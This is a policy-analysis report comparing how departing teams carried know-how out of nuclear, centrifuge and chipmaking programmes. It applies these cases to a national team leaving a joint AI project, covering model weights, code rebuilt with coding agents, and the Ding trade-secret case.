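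Much of the evidence above supports this criticism. Los Alamos grew to 3,000 people because it needed many workers who were not designers, and factory workers filled the gaps in the documents. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), based on fieldwork at Los Alamos, describes the work behind a single Cold War nuclear test. Theoretical and experimental physicists, materials experts, several kinds of engineers, machinists and technicians worked on it for six months to five years, constantly negotiating over the schedule. Newcomers who took part learned physics and engineering, and also how the groups dealt with one another.

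Because knowledge changes form, as Sims points out, it is harder to tell when anyone has lost it. Dennis gives an example from biology. When laboratories first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into machines, and a biologist now needs only to learn the machine. Losing a tacit skill therefore matters only if nobody has found another way to do the job, and we can't find that out by counting retiring experts.

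If the criticism is right, a lost capability would also be harder to rebuild in one respect. A state could recover knowledge held by fifty individual designers by recruiting a few of them. But if much of the knowledge consists of working relationships between groups, the state would need to recruit people from several specialties who had learned to work together.

### Small teams and old technology

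Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, disputes the idea that reinvention must be slow. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, using the history of its development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled imports.

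Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 programmes and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges using "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The blogger Milan (2025), citing Kemp's article in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, describes a workforce of a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, far fewer people than gathered at Los Alamos.

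Kemp's explanation is that the technology stayed the same while states became more capable. Engineers in a developing country in the 1990s did not need to inherit the particular skills of engineers from the 1960s, because their ordinary training and tools had made the problem easier. This is a difficulty for the uninvention argument. A break of two generations would erode the old skills, but general engineering would improve over the same period, and that improvement might outweigh the loss.

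His evidence does not settle the matter for weapons design, because a state that can make bomb material with centrifuges still has to design the weapon. He also studied the basic centrifuge, not the best one available. Staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission drew that distinction in 1960, when they advised that classification could limit only the spread of the latest advances in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes their advice, which also called for safeguards on exports. On that reasoning, secrecy can preserve a lead in the newest methods for a while but does little to protect older ones.

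Kemp does name one remaining barrier, which is that a state must be able to run a research and development programme. He says that political, bureaucratic and cultural weaknesses seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. MacKenzie and Spinardi attributed Iraq's slow progress to a shortage of skilled staff, and both explanations may be right. The ability to run a programme also resembles Sims's transactional knowledge, since both involve getting different specialists to produce something together. If that comparison holds, Kemp's finding weakens the claim that builders need inherited craft skills but leaves the organisational side of Sims's account largely intact.

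### Laboratories that stopped testing

Two breaks in American testing offer some evidence on how fast skill decays. The first was a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people increasingly trusted their computer programs during it, especially after some senior colleagues had left. One recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affects weapons. The recollections come from people with a view on testing, but the test result did not depend on their opinions. The danger they describe is harder to notice than forgetting, because the remaining staff became more confident.

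The second break began in 1992. The federal government cancelled its orders for new nuclear weapons in June, and Congress imposed a moratorium on tests in September. Until then, McNamara writes, the laboratory's projects had overlapped, so staff used the same skills several times a year. Newcomers learned by taking part, and experienced people confirmed what they knew. The government usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years, which kept the designers at work. The moratorium stopped all of this, but the laboratory still had to certify every year that the existing weapons would function.

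In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a substitute for nuclear testing, in which scientists would assess the weapons through computer simulations, small experiments that did not produce a nuclear explosion, inspections of ageing parts and the records of past tests. McNamara found that the weapons staff were still adjusting to this some years later, and had come to speak of time as a cause of decay, where they had once thought of it as a regular cycle of renewal. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, one worried that there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify weapons that nobody had tested.

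McNamara's account supports the claim that the old apprenticeship depended on practice and broke down without it. It doesn't prove that the knowledge is slipping away or show how much ability the laboratories lost, which is hard to measure because the clearest check would be a full test. The staff also kept working with weapons every day, so this was far from the long and complete interruption that MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined. Some of the old knowledge may have changed form in the way Sims describes, into better simulations and new experiments.

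Later scholarship has looked beyond skills. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is one process among several. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already said that uninvention would also need control over nuclear materials and a change in what states saw as their interests.

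### What carries over to AI

A team that left a joint AI project could be training models at home within weeks if its government had the computers ready, so the claim that knowledge lapses without practice would hardly apply to it. The claim would apply more if the state had no suitable data centre and the team spent two years waiting for one. Even then, forgetting would probably set the team back less than missing two years of other people's progress.

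The project they leave could be in a worse position. If six engineers maintained the rules for filtering its training data, and all six came from the withdrawing state, the project would keep the code and documents, but its remaining staff would be reading them much as Livermore's newcomers read the files from Los Alamos. A joint project therefore has reason to spread each skill across several nationalities, even though this makes it more likely that any departing team will include someone with that skill.

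AI developers can also relearn a skill much faster than weapons designers could. A nuclear test took months or years to prepare, and designers could not place instruments where they most wanted measurements, because doing so would have stopped the device from working. An AI team can train a small model in a few hours, record any number inside it, change one setting and try again. With thousands of small runs, an AI researcher might learn much sooner what a weapons designer learned over ten years from a limited number of tests.

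Small runs can mislead, though, and a departing team with few chips might have to extrapolate from them for years. It could repeat the mistake made during the 1958 moratorium, growing steadily more confident in predictions it could not check.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on manufacture. Weapons staff complained that no two batches of material were quite the same and that the documents always left something out. Software, by contrast, can be copied exactly. A departing team that takes no files has to write its programs again, but once one engineer has done so, all her colleagues can use them. Code is also a set of exact instructions, so AI developers make a good part of their know-how explicit simply by doing their jobs, though their research taste may stay tacit.

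Controls on chips are roughly comparable to controls on nuclear material. The shortage of nuclear material has been the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and a shortage of chips would similarly limit a returning team. But companies sell chips for many ordinary purposes, so a government could usually buy them more easily than it could obtain material for a bomb, unless other states restricted the sale.

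The states in the table had an advantage in developing the hydrogen bomb because they had already built one kind of nuclear weapon. The members of a departing AI team would likewise have built frontier models before. But those states generally still had the organisations that built their first bombs, whereas a departing team would have to replace the specialists it left behind and learn to work with the new ones.

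## What departing teams carried out in earlier technologies

Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War is the closest historical match to a national team leaving a joint AI project, because Britain had to build a weapons organisation around a few returning specialists. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. When the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, they had to continue without their American colleagues or the laboratory's files. They tested a bomb in October 1952.

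Other cases help show how much depended on the people. The Soviet Union had papers from Los Alamos but none of its staff. The Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, reportedly without notes, and rebuilt a Soviet centrifuge in the United States. More recently, former engineers of the Dutch company ASML have reportedly helped China build a prototype of a machine that only ASML sells.

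### The British mission

By 1943 Britain's bomb programme had fallen far behind America's. Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year, while the Americans expected their programme to cost more than a billion dollars. The physicist James Chadwick, Britain's senior technical adviser, concluded that his country should give up any wartime project at home and send its scientists to America.

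*The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) names 19 members of the mission who went to Los Alamos. The laboratory put them into its existing groups but assigned none to those that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi count more than 20, perhaps because they include consultants such as the hydrodynamics expert Geoffrey Taylor. By either count, the British were less than 1% of a technical staff that reached about 3,000. The 40 leavers in the hypothetical AI project would be 10% of its researchers.

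The British held a disproportionate number of senior posts. Six led joint British and American groups and a seventh led a section. Most worked on assembling the bomb or on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. James Tuck proposed the shaped explosive charges that squeezed the metal evenly. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, later called British help "absolutely essential" to its work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, thought the Americans would have managed without British help.

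President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the act made passing on "restricted data", civilian as well as military, punishable by death. The British had already begun planning their own plutonium production, and Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates their plans for a weapon to January 1947.

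### What the mission could write down

The British team had agreed to leave its written records at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, its members helped compile a working manual from memory after they returned home, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American plutonium bomb without repeating the laboratory's work.

The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain the principle behind it, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was sketchy, probably because they had not worked in the groups that studied it. None of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They also had to work out how to produce and handle polonium, another radioactive material in the bomb, and to repeat experiments because they had left the files with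 the numerical results behind.

The team also struggled to manufacture parts in Britain that its members had helped design at Los Alamos, evidently because the design work had not taught them how. They felt confident about the explosive charges, but they never found a way to stop the charges shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and they ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape. They often had to invent techniques for building the firing circuits, which the production workers then had to practise.

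The British team also could not copy the Nagasaki bomb exactly. The Americans had assembled it on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. In September 1950 William Penney, the project's leader and a veteran of Los Alamos, reluctantly changed the design, and the team changed it again the following year. Each change took the design further from what they remembered. A departing AI team could have a similar problem if its government's data centre used different chips.

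The programme grew until its veterans were a small share of the staff. Plans from November 1944 called for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, with more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. Even if all 19 members of the mission had joined, they would have been less than 2% of the weapons staff.

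Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello Islands, off Australia, five years and nine months after the government decided to build one in January 1947. Los Alamos had needed 27 months from the arrival of its first recruits to its first test. The comparison is unfair to Britain, which had to produce its own plutonium on a much smaller budget while other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. But the delay still mattered, because the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the same year that Britain reached the level its scientists had seen in 1945.

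Fakley writes that when Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. He was an official at the Ministry of Defence and Penney edited his text, so neither had much reason to play down the British achievement. If he is right, the shared start at Los Alamos may explain some of the similarity, but both countries were also working with the same physics.

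### Fuchs's papers without Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission, was closely involved in designing the core of the plutonium bomb. He was also a Soviet spy. Dennis points out that Britain could consult Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had the documents he passed on.

Klaus Fuchs's spying helped the British too. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that it gave him an outstanding memory of the work at Los Alamos, and that he was the only one among his colleagues who had removed written material. The British manual therefore didn't come purely from memory, and an honest team could probably recall less than this case suggests.

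No Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. They were already developing their own bomb but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked. Khariton later said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists also had little experience of mass production, so in 1948 the programme brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

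The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, about four years after Khariton received the papers and sooner than the British tested theirs. Stalin gave the project enormous priority and mobilised the whole country to create an atomic industry, whereas Penney's team had to compete for staff. The difference in timing therefore mostly reflects how quickly each state could build factories and reactors, and is weak evidence that a good set of documents is worth more than 19 experienced people.

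Having people from Los Alamos does not seem to have spared the British much difficulty with explosive casting or firing systems. Soviet chemical engineers, working from documents, struggled to cast large blocks of explosive of even quality and to make them detonate uniformly. The British also struggled with casting, and both teams had to work hard on their firing systems.

Dennis concludes that engineers in both countries reinvented the tacit knowledge instead of receiving it. That seems right for manufacturing, but it may go too far for the rest of the British work. Penney and his colleagues had seen a laboratory grow from a few groups to thousands of people and had led some of those groups. This experience (Sims's transactional knowledge) would not appear in a list of components. Nobody can say how many months it saved them, because there is no British programme without it to compare.

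### A centrifuge rebuilt from memory

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, while the lighter ones, which contain the uranium-235 that a bomb needs, collect near the centre. During the Second World War, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia tried to build one for the American bomb project, but his machines kept breaking down and the project dropped them in 1944.

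Soviet officials also set captured German and Austrian specialists to work on the centrifuge. *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004) describes a team of about 60 experts under the physicist Max Steenbeck, with Zippe as lead experimenter. The work took years of tinkering. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), drawing on Kemp's history of the machine, explains that three changes eventually solved nearly all the mechanical problems. The spinning cylinder rested on the tip of a needle, loose bearings let it settle around its own centre of mass, and electromagnetic fields drove it like the moving part of an electric motor. None of these changes required special materials or engineering unknown in Beams's day.

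The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956. According to Bernstein's *Where Those Reactors and Centrifuges Came From*, they did not let him take documents, but he was able to reconstruct his work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that he realised at a 1957 conference how far ahead his Soviet team had been. Until then, he had not known that the West did not know how to build the centrifuge. Staff on a joint AI project might also not realise which of their routine habits are unusual until they compare notes with outsiders.

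The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington for a briefing in early 1957, the National Security Archive reports, and in 1958 gave him a contract to duplicate his Soviet work. He did this in Beams's department at the University of Virginia. A progress report from July 1959 included photographs of the main components.

One man re-created in about two years what had taken a team of 60 much longer. He could because the insight was compact and he had done the experiments himself. His hosts had also worked on centrifuges since about 1940, so they could immediately use what he showed them. The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, spread in a similar way in the 1930s. Dennis writes that only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere, and that even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, brought in a graduate of the inventor's laboratory to be sure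 of success.

But Zippe had rebuilt one machine, and enriching uranium takes hundreds or thousands of them connected in a chain. Burr (2015) quotes a February 1960 study by the contractor Union Carbide, which found no sign that anyone had successfully run even two together. The study evidently missed Soviet progress, but it shows how much work remained in the West after Zippe had passed on what he knew. He resembles a researcher who leaves an AI project able to rebuild one excellent component of its training system, but not the rest.

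### From memory back to paper

Zippe's American work was unclassified, so his reports were public. According to Physics Today, one of them later helped Iraqi scientists with their centrifuges. Much of what the West had lacked was therefore knowledge that could be written down but had not yet been.

In 1960 the American government began to classify centrifuge research and reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. This did not stop Zippe from taking what he knew abroad. According to the Wilson Center's account of a talk by the engineer Houston Wood, Zippe had to choose between secret work and leaving the country. He left and continued improving centrifuges in Germany.

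The written record still left out a practical detail that Iran's engineers needed. They had all the materials, but many of their centrifuges became unbalanced and were destroyed. They eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to upset the balance. An experienced colleague could have taken a few seconds to tell them to wear gloves. Physics Today estimates that they lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work to the mistake.

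The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had both documents and first-hand experience of a working programme. Bernstein writes that Khan joined the Dutch branch of the uranium-enrichment consortium Urenco in 1972, where his job was to translate German centrifuge plans into Dutch. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he answered his government's call for scientists abroad to come home. Burr stresses that espionage was not enough, and that Pakistan also needed secret purchasing networks to obtain the equipment.

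Khan's return fits a wider pattern. The Physics Today article argues that successful nuclear programmes have nearly always relied on their own citizens, many of whom trained in foreign laboratories before going home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran his country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of their training was in peaceful technology, yet it helped South Africa build weapons. American officials in the 1990s, by contrast, feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to other states.

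Returning nationals seem to have been a more common route for know-how than hired foreigners, but there are exceptions. The Soviet Union used Zippe and his fellow prisoners, and according to Dennis, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach it one specialised skill. Training abroad did not guarantee success, since Iraq sent people to foreign laboratories and never built a bomb. For the members of a joint AI project, the pattern means that the staff most likely to carry its skills to another state are the ones a member government openly sent to the project.

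### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

A recent case comes from chipmaking. Manufacturers print the finest circuits on advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost around $250 million each. Only ASML makes them commercially, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers had built it by reverse engineering the company's machines.

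The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers. China had begun an aggressive drive in 2019 to attract semiconductor experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit was surprised to receive an identification card in a false name along with his bonus, and once inside he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. According to Reuters' sources, reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge of the technology.

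The team also had hardware to study. It took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through companies that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera above each desk records the work, and they get a bonus when they succeed. The cameras seem meant to turn a skill into a record that other people can use, and a government could do the same with researchers returning from an AI project.

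By December 2025 the prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor because attempts to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, had failed. Its main weakness was the optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, so a retired ASML engineer would probably know what the mirrors have to do but not how Zeiss makes them. Similarly, the British veterans knew what the bomb's plutonium parts were for, but not how to make them.

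ASML built its first working EUV lithography prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercially available chips until 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from its own prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Either date would mean a much shorter gap than ASML's 18 years, but making a first working chip is far easier than building a machine that a factory can rely on. The Chinese team also knew from the start that the method works.

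Most of this account comes from a few unnamed people, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, responded to Reuters. It is unclear how many former ASML engineers took part, or whether any brought documents. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cites a China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities were guilty of a "massive security failure". That criticism may expect too much of them, since ASML says it can't restrict where former employees work, and European privacy laws limit its ability to track them. A joint AI project would have even less control over researchers whose own government had called them home.

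### Documents, practice and breadth

The table compares the four main cases.

| Case | People who moved | What they had on paper | What they still had to work out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bomb | 19 scientists who had worked in several groups | A manual written from memory, and material that Fuchs had removed | Plutonium metallurgy, manufacture of explosives and circuits, a changed design | Five years and nine months to a test |
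| Soviet bomb | None from Los Alamos | A detailed diagram and description | Most of the experiments, and how to run an atomic industry | About four years to a test |
| Zippe's centrifuge | One experimenter from a team of about 60 | Reportedly nothing | How to link machines into a plant | About two years for one machine |
| Chinese EUV prototype | An unknown number of former ASML engineers | Unknown | Precision optics, reliability, working chips | About six years to a prototype |

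Documents were much more useful for choosing a direction than for making things. Khariton's team learned from Fuchs's papers which design had worked, and later centrifuge builders learned the same from Zippe's published reports. A departing AI team would take much of this guidance home even without documents, since its members would remember which approaches the project had adopted and which it had given up.

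The role of hands-on experience is clearest in Zippe's case, where the task was small enough for one skilled person to know nearly all of it. Someone who had only read about the centrifuge might have described the needle bearing correctly and still failed to make the machine run. The former ASML engineers seem to have brought similar experience to the Chinese team, though the evidence is weaker because the team could also take apart real components.

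The breadth of a departing team's experience mattered more as the product became larger. The British had people experienced in theory and explosives but nobody from plutonium metallurgy, which they had to learn at home. The Chinese team had people from ASML but apparently could not match Zeiss on mirrors. In both cases the most obvious gap was in work that the leavers had never done, so a joint project might predict a departing team's weaknesses fairly well from its members' past assignments. The prediction would underestimate the team if it ignored what people learn from each other at lunch or in meetings, and overestimate it if it assumed that everyone who had worked on a component could make one.

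The cases don't allow a firm ranking of the three. The Soviet Union had documents and no veterans, and it still overtook Britain, which had both. This doesn't establish that experienced people are unimportant, but nor does the British case establish that they saved much time.

### Money and materials

Resources differed between these cases at least as much as knowledge did. The Union Carbide study that Burr describes tried to estimate how much resources matter by forecasting, in 1960, how long different countries would need to produce bomb-grade uranium with the same centrifuge. The estimates were about five years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for one with limited industry such as Brazil, and eight, or 60% longer than the first group, for a non-industrial one such as Egypt, which would also need outside help. Countries with more industry also had more skilled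 engineers, so the differences may not be due to resources alone.

Most of the better-known cases had some success. Burr describes a less successful attempt from 1954, when Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges and tried to buy three machines. The occupation authorities refused the sale, and Brazil obtained the machines only a few years later. In 1960 an American official dismissed them as slightly obsolete and saw little danger that Brazil could develop them far enough to make weapons. Historians write less about failures like this than about bomb tests, so the surviving record probably makes it look easier than it was to turn returning experts into a working programme.

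The nuclear programmes spent much of the time shown in the table producing their materials from scratch. An AI team with ready access to chips would not have to do this, so it might rebuild its work considerably faster than Penney's team did. Any delay would depend more on gaps in what its members knew.

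## Model weights and code

Gernot Zippe could rebuild a Soviet centrifuge from memory because one experienced person could know nearly all of it. Nobody could rebuild a large model's weights that way, since they are a list of numbers too long for anyone to read. But engineers read and write code every day, and they remember how a program works long after they have forgotten the exact lines.

### Eight thousand lifetimes of memory

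Developers can often store each weight in one byte instead of two with little loss of quality, which shrinks the file for a trillion-weight model to one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult retains around a billion bits of information from experience, which is less than one bit for each waking second over 70 years. Some of his methods used measurements of how fast people take in and lose information, and others worked back from what people must know to perform as well as they do. By his estimate, the weight file contains as much information as 8,000 people remember from their entire lives.

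Estimates based on anatomy are far larger. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes some that start from the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells. People have between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and if each stored a few bits, a brain would have room for the whole file. But Merkle points out that some synapses may not contribute to memory, and he prefers Landauer's approach because it measures what people retain. Landauer made the same distinction in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

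Even a large error in Landauer's figure would not change the conclusion. If people retained 100 times as much as he thought, one person would still need 80 lifetimes to memorize the file. A model with only a billion weights, tiny by current standards, would take eight lifetimes to memorize at his original figure.

Weights therefore leave a project only as files, and anyone with access can easily copy them. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit-per-second connection. The project can make access much harder by keeping the weights on a few guarded servers and blocking large transfers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND benchmark that keeps weights off laptops and other local devices. They doubt that any organisation could isolate its algorithmic insights so completely.

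A joint project might choose to give up this advantage. Its members might each want to run the shared model in their own data centres, for example in their hospitals or defence ministries. A state with the weights on its own machines would still have them after it withdrew, without needing to smuggle them out, and the others would have to trust its promise to delete them. To avoid this, the project could run the model on servers that no single member controls and let the members use it over a network. Each state would then depend on the others for access, which some governments might not accept.

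### What a copied model gives its holder

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune the model as well as run it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular purpose, and it requires none of the original research. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. A one-terabyte model would fit on ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, although serving millions of users would take many more.

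The holder also needs software that combines the weights in the right order. Free programs do this for common designs. If the project used an unusual design, an outside thief might have to work out how the parts fit together, but a returning engineer would probably remember.

The weights alone don't show how to make a better model. They are the end result of training and don't record which documents the project used, the order in which the model saw them, or the settings that engineers changed partway through. A holder could improve the copied model for a while by training it on new data. To build a larger one from scratch, it would need the data recipe and the project's practical knowledge of hyperparameters. Until it had them, its copy would fall further behind with each new model the project trained.

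Weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention in a footnote. A thief could tell from the size and arrangement of the blocks of numbers in the file how many layers the model has, how wide they are and whether it sends different inputs to different specialised parts. A thief who also had a copy from before post-training could see which weights that stage had changed, though not which examples had changed them. With the right prompts, the model might also reproduce passages from its training data. The learning rate, the filtering rules and the failed runs are much harder to recover from the file. Because stolen weights would expose some methods, the RAND researchers treat security for the weights as a foundation for protecting insights.

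A departing team would learn little about the project's methods from the weights, because its members already know the model's design. But they would gain more from a copy than most thieves would, because they know the model's weaknesses and how it responded to earlier fine-tuning, and so could adapt it faster. They could also train other models on its answers. If the model is good at programming, as the leading ones now are, it could help them rewrite the software they had left behind.

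### The text of a program and its design

The text of a training program is much smaller than the weights. If a project's pipeline has 50,000 lines of about 40 characters each, then at eight bits a character it contains 16 million bits, or 1.6% of what Landauer thought people retain over their lives. The text would therefore fit in a person's memory, but at the average rate his figure implies, an engineer would need more than a year to learn it, while learning nothing else. Compressing the text might cut this to a few months. In practice nobody tries, because engineers have no reason to learn code word for word.

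Engineers remember the design of the code. Suppose an engineer worked for two years on the part of the pipeline that saves the model's progress so that a run can resume after a breakdown. After she leaves, she might not remember any function names, but she could draw the pipeline from memory and explain what each component receives and passes on. She would also know that the project saves progress in the background because an earlier version stopped every chip while it wrote to disk.

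An experienced engineer can write a working version from a description at that level, without having to find a crucible or train production workers as the British bomb project did. The team could also start from free software for the more ordinary parts and write only what was special to the project.

The details are harder to recover. A program used for several years contains hundreds of fixes for rare problems, and each may be only a line or a number. One fix might make the program wait three seconds before reconnecting to a faulty machine, because two seconds was sometimes too short. The engineer who added it may remember it, but her colleagues probably never knew about it. A team that rebuilt the pipeline would run into many of the same problems and fix them again.

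### Half a million lines in 11 days

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, could make this rebuilding much less work. In the most striking example so far, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Rust prevents many of the memory errors his team had been fixing one at a time.

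Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. For 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on the translation at once. Some wrote code, others looked for faults in it, and Sumner watched for problems in the process and changed the agents' instructions. The work cost about $165,000 at the standard price. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He counts 19 faults that the new version introduced and says the team has fixed them all. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

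The example overstates what agents could do for a departing team, mainly because these agents had the original code. Sumner asked for a translation that followed the Zig version closely, file by file, so the agents seldom had to decide how the program should work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they produced the whole first draft in about two days. None of it worked yet, and they spent most of the remaining time correcting it until it passed Bun's existing tests. Those tests make more than a million separate checks, and they could run on the new version because Sumner's team had written them in a language other than Zig or Rust. A departing team would have neither the code nor the tests.

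One of the 19 faults came from a single wrong number. Bun stores long filenames in a list that grows in blocks, and the Zig code set the block size at 2,048. An agent used 64 as a temporary value, and nobody replaced it. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects reached the limit. Sumner's team could look up the right number in the old code, but a team working from memory would have to discover that the number mattered and then find a good value by experiment.

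### Programs rebuilt without the source

*MirrorCode*, a test developed by the research organisation Epoch AI and the AI evaluation group METR, comes closer to a departing team's situation. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original program and look at some of the tests, but their version must also reproduce its output exactly on tests they haven't seen.

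*Links for 2026-04-12* (Axis of Ordinary, 2026) quotes the developers' early finding that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines, a job they estimated would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that a later version, Opus 4.7, completed a task with the same time estimate in 14 hours for $251. Opus 4.7 had the best overall score when the full results came out, but *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (The Decoder) puts that score at only 56% and adds that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600. These scores date from mid-2026, and newer models probably do better.

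Researchers at Meta got much worse results from a similar test, *ProgramBench* (2026). For each of 200 programs, ranging from small tools to the SQLite database, agents received only the finished program and its documentation. None of the nine models fully reproduced any program, and the best passed 95% of the checks on 3% of the programs. The models also tended to put everything in one large file, unlike human programmers, which would make the code harder for a team to maintain. MirrorCode's agents had sample tests and unusually large budgets, which may explain part of the difference.

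Both tests may also overstate the agents' ability, because the source code of many well-known programs is public and a model may have learned some of it in training. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for ProgramBench, which require agents to work from a program's behaviour even if they recognise it, but a model can't set aside what it has already learned. A model would not have this advantage with the secret code of a joint project.

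Unlike these agents, a departing team could no longer run the project's software to see what it does, but its task would otherwise be easier. Clark quotes the developers' point that an agent without the source has to devise a structure for the entire program, and the returning engineers would already know the structure. They also wouldn't have to match the old software exactly, since any code that trained a good model would do. They could start much as Sumner did, when he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert the Zig code and had it write the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. The engineers would spend longer, perhaps several weeks, describing each component from memory.

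Rebuilding the code from memory would be cheap. Bun's translation cost about 31 cents a line. Even if rebuilding cost ten times as much, a 50,000-line pipeline would cost about $150,000, or 0.03% of the half a billion dollars that Abecassis and colleagues give for the leading training run of 2025.

Checking the code would take longer. Tests of a toolkit like Bun usually give a clear pass or fail within minutes, but training code can contain a mistake and still run normally. It might show the model some documents twice, for instance, and the only sign may be a slightly worse model weeks later. Other faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, so a team couldn't find them on a small cluster. Coding agents can suggest causes, but somebody still has to notice that something is wrong and pay for the trial runs. Agents therefore seem likely to save a returning team much of the time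 spent writing code, but considerably less of the time spent getting a large run to work.

Even that saving would reduce the protection a project gets from the size of its code. The code itself is still hard to carry away, but a good description of a large system may be only a few dozen pages long, and agents are getting better at turning descriptions into programs. A project that restricted access to its code but let everyone attend the design meetings would therefore keep less secret each year.

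### Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding's is one of the few criminal convictions involving AI know-how. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded them to his own computer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At the trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The pages described how to build and run the computers behind large AI models. As far as the reports show, they did not include any model's weights.

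During his last year at Google, Ding also founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". So Ding was offering what he had learned on the job as well as what he had copied, although prosecutors built their case on the copies.

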